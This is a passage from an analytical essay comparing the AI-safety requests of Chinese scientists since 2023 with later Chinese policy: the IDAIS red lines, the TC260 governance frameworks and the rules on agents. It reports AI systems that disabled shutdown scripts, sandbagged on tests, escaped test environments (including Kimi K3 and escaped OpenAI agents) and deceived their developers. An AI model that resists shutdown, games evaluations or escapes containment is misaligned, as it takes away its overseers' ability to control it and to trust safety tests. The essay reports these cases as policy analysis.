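It doesn't follow that the scientists wrote the government's policy, because the committee worked under the ministry and officials may have supplied the phrase. The norms list it alongside the right to refuse an AI service or withdraw from one, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of ordinary users at least as much as runaway AI. The norms also warn people not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", and CSET notes that they contain no penalties or method of enforcement. By contrast, in 2023 the scientists wanted to turn an existing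 principle into law, with a definite trigger for shutdown.

### Dissent, advice or diplomacy?

Little in this looks like dissent. Zeng signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in May he signed the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. He then briefed the Security Council and chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and in November Cui and Chen still described him as a member of the national committee. In 2025 he, Yao and Xue joined the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

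Part of the gap between Wu and the scientists comes from their different jobs. A vice-minister speaks from an approved text and commits his government to what he says. Scientists can ask for a power to halt development without setting up the regulator or dealing with the companies. What Wu left out is therefore weak evidence that he disagreed with them. His support for open release is better evidence, because the scientists' plan would have to restrict it. Asking for more than a government has agreed to is also not the same as opposing it. The British and American governments signed the Bletchley Declaration too, and it would be odd to call Bengio and Russell dissidents for wanting more.

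The scientists seem to have formed their views independently. Sheehan traces Yao's public remarks on AI safety back to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors warned that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao was an establishment figure, the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Both men spoke up before the release of ChatGPT and the American chip controls of 2022, so neither could have been reacting to those events.

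The evidence best fits the view that the scientists were advising their government as insiders, which is compatible with having independent views. Sheehan explains that academics fill China's official advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while company executives have a weaker one. Professors who wanted stricter rules could reasonably expect officials to listen. This account fits Xue, Gao Qiqi and Zeng better than the other three, whose influence seems to have rested more on their reputations. It doesn't explain why they published their advice alongside foreigners in England, but the Ditchley statement was addressed to governments everywhere, and Chinese advisers have no private channel to Washington or London.

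Drexel went further, telling Henshall that Chinese authorities tend to dislike petitions and demands, so it was striking to see prominent scientists call for tighter regulation just before a diplomatic summit. He "wouldn't be surprised" if they had cleared the call with officials first. This was a guess about the paper, not the Ditchley statement. Some support for his guess came later, when Chinese officials attended the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* presented their attendance as tacit endorsement. However, officials may have come to support the meetings only after seeing what the first one produced.

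The wording of the Ditchley statement suggests that officials had little involvement in it. An official editor would surely have added something about equal rights to AI, developing countries or the United Nations, and the text mentions none of these. If anyone in Beijing cleared it, they probably did so without changing it.

Drexel also thought that taking part in safety discussions might give China time to work on its own AI. China was behind the United States in AI in late 2023. Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies Chinese technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. A general slowdown would have held back the leading American developers first. Sheehan adds that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley Declaration kept them involved while requiring them to give up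 very little.

Slowing the Americans down is a plausible motive for the government, but less so for the scientists, who asked for controls that would have bound Chinese laboratories too. It also doesn't fully fit Wu's speech. If that were the government's main aim, it could have backed the scientists' demand for proof of safety before deployment. Wu instead asked for shared knowledge and open release, which would help China catch up whether or not anyone slowed down.

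## Has Chinese policy moved towards the scientists' requests since 2023?

By late 2026 Chinese officials were talking about loss of control far more plainly than Wu had at Bletchley, and the country's main guidance on AI safety described models that refuse to shut down. But the scientists had asked for laws, and none of their five main requests has become law in the form they wanted. They have also changed some of their requests.

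### What the later IDAIS statements added

The Ditchley signatories wanted red lines but did not name any. When IDAIS met again, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists proposed five. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to gain undue power. None should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might do these things, which would make safety tests unreliable.

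The Beijing signatories again asked for registration, covering large training runs as well as models, and for one third of research budgets to go to safety. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's AI rules. They replaced the earlier demand for the immediate shutdown of every copy of a system that crosses a red line with one that is much easier to achieve, that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

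Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, among them Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, so some signatories worked at companies that the rules would bind. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say these officials "expressed enthusiasm", but don't name them.

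IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, gives more detail on how developers would prove safety. It adopts the "safety case" from engineering, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe. Developers would need one only for models above certain capability thresholds, and limited testing would be enough for the rest. The signatories admit that the science needed to control very advanced systems does not yet exist.

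Parts of the Venice text are softer than the earlier texts. It says states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. It also says research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, but does not mention a third. The scientists also asked for an international body to bring safety authorities together, which put them closer to Beijing's position on institutions than they had been in 2023.

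The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with misalignment, which earlier statements had mostly treated as a future danger. The signatories said some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that allow outsiders to verify compliance, and research into systems that are safe by design. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi signed, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that helps write AI standards.

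The statement from the London meeting of April 2026, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), turned to misuse. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They want governments and developers to agree, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release. They consider delay particularly important for openly released models. To reduce the biological risk, they suggest removing dangerous material from the training data, but concede that this would only buy time. Near the end, they mention loss of control as one of the later risks for which the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

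Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed the declaration in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao's views have not softened. MIRI records that in June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Xue has focused more on institutions. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he described the many regional and bilateral AI agreements as fragmented and less effective than they should be. Zeng said on the same panel that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

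A call to prohibit superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further than any IDAIS statement. MIRI's memo lists two earlier appeals that Zeng signed but does not mention this one. The omission is poor evidence of whether he or the others backed it.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The government has responded to these concerns most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024.

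The first, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), came out in September 2024, ten months after the Bletchley summit and six months after Wu's March 2024 speech in Beijing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the first Chinese framework of this kind to explicitly include a loss-of-control scenario. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

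In 2025 the committee added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about the abuse of openly released models. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He was writing on the regulator's website, so praise was to be expected.

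TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific than the earlier version because there was more to describe. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. According to the framework, such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests work. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether this will outrun human foresight and control.

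Several of these behaviours would breach the Beijing red lines on deception, power seeking and cyberattacks. But the committee lists them as risks to manage, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid them. In the opening principles, the committee also makes AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and promises room for trial and error in supervised "sandboxes". It counts export controls by "individual countries", a reference to American policy, as a supply-chain risk, much as the Global AI Governance Initiative did in 2023.

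None of this binds anyone directly. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products. Chinese companies have good reason to care what their regulators think, so the benchmark probably carries more weight than a professional body's advice would.

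### The association and the rules on agents

The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, is a coalition of existing institutions. China presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that July, a state planning commission official confirms that the institutions set up the association "with the support of the government".

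The association, whose leaders include scientists who asked for binding controls in 2023, has so far mainly brought people together and promoted voluntary commitments. It ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, where CAICT's head warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The same session produced an updated set of company commitments, covering safety teams, testing, data and infrastructure security, and openness about models. Twenty-two companies had signed. One commitment now mentions "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" without defining them, and Concordia AI found the published examples of company practices fairly generic.

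Policy on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, is more detailed. In May 2026 the internet regulator issued joint guidelines on them. The Straits Times reports that under these guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws.

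This is closer to the Ditchley shutdown rule than anything Wu offered, but a large gap remains. Being able to block one agent does not commit a developer to withdrawing the underlying model, and no particular behaviour obliges anyone to withdraw it.

### The five requests in late 2026

Much of the disagreement about how strict China is comes from confusing two kinds of control. Content rules govern what a model outputs, and China has had compulsory ones for years. Capability rules would govern what a model is able to do, such as breaking into a power company's network. A model can pass a content test by refusing to answer certain questions and still be able to do such things.

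| Request of 2023 | Chinese policy in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Registration above a capability threshold | Compulsory algorithm registration, not built around dangerous capabilities | Law, but for other purposes |
| Independent audits | Developers may commission outside assessments | Guidance |
| Red lines with shutdown | Developers should be able to interrupt and block agents | Guidance on interruption; no mandatory trigger |
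| Approval before deployment | Security reviews, and ethics reviews of some autonomous systems | Partly law; no proof of safety |
| One third of research spending | General calls for more investment | Apparently absent |

The measures in the first and fourth rows can't count as movement towards the scientists' requests since the Ditchley statement. Registration and security reviews already existed when the statement appeared, and the ethics reviews date from the same month. However, regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to these procedures.

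Policy on audits has moved a little towards the scientists' requests. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official researcher said that the 2026 framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, who works at the regulator's data and technology centre, said China still urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the standards allow third-party assessment, whereas the Ditchley signatories wanted it for every frontier model.

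The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 conference, recommends more investment in safety and in making models easier to understand, but gives no figure. The scientists' Venice and London texts don't repeat the one-third target either.

The best Chinese work on capabilities comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning levels for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and scheming by the model. An accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against them. A regulator could adopt these thresholds immediately, but for now they are voluntary guidelines for developers.

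Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what the present rules leave out. In August 2026, when the model was already available to download, it got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The London proposal would have required testing before release for any model with strong enough cyber abilities, and might have delayed its release.

### What officials said in 2026

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang opened it. MIRI quotes him calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The standards committee copied that list almost word for word into its framework two months later, so the speech influenced at least the guidance.

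China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six main risks in an essay in September. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one was a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He might well support stricter controls, but he would want them to protect the state from foreign models and unwelcome content at least as much as to protect humanity from runaway AI.

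On the same weekend, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow frontier development. The Chinese foreign ministry responded on Monday 14 September, the day the new framework came out. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper sound governance, and called for "open and inclusive development". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also warned in his appeal that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo may have been objecting mostly to that warning, so he was not necessarily rejecting the scientists' concerns. However, he did not take up the call for a slowdown, even though the scientists' 2023 paper had asked governments to be ready to pause development.

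Talks with the United States have produced a little more. After a summit later that month, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The channel resembles one small part of what the scientists proposed in Venice. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account used the familiar phrase about always keeping AI under human control.

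### Has the gap narrowed?

Changes in the substance of official texts support the view that Chinese policy has moved towards the scientists' requests. In 2023 the official texts did not explain how people might lose control of AI. The 2026 framework does, with examples similar to those in the Shanghai statement. It also proposes studying common rules for catastrophic risks and taking timely action against threats to human survival.

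There are also signs that experts helped bring this about. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said in July 2025 that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The standards committee's 2026 warning uses nearly the same words (超出人类的预判和掌控). This could be coincidence, or both could have taken the phrase from elsewhere, but it is consistent with experts having influenced the committee.

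The two sides have also come closer on open release. Wu simply encouraged it, while the committee now acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The scientists ask for delay and filtered training data, which would still allow most open models. Chinese developers gained a practical argument for open release in July 2026, when the American company Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

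Sceptics can point out that all this has demanded very little of developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 version, argues that the government has grown more cautious and that academic debate seems to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". The regulator has not hurried to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and maintains its influence through the yearly framework instead. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That belief gives them less reason to require proof of safety before a release.

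The sceptics are right about enforcement, but more than the wording has changed. Companies can see from detailed guidance what a regulator may ask about next, and Chinese regulators now have a written account of the dangers that the scientists described in 2023. Regulators have no duty to act on this account, but a general AI law could create one. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into such legislation. One draft by legal scholars would regulate AI by level of risk and govern advanced systems more strictly, but it has no legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.
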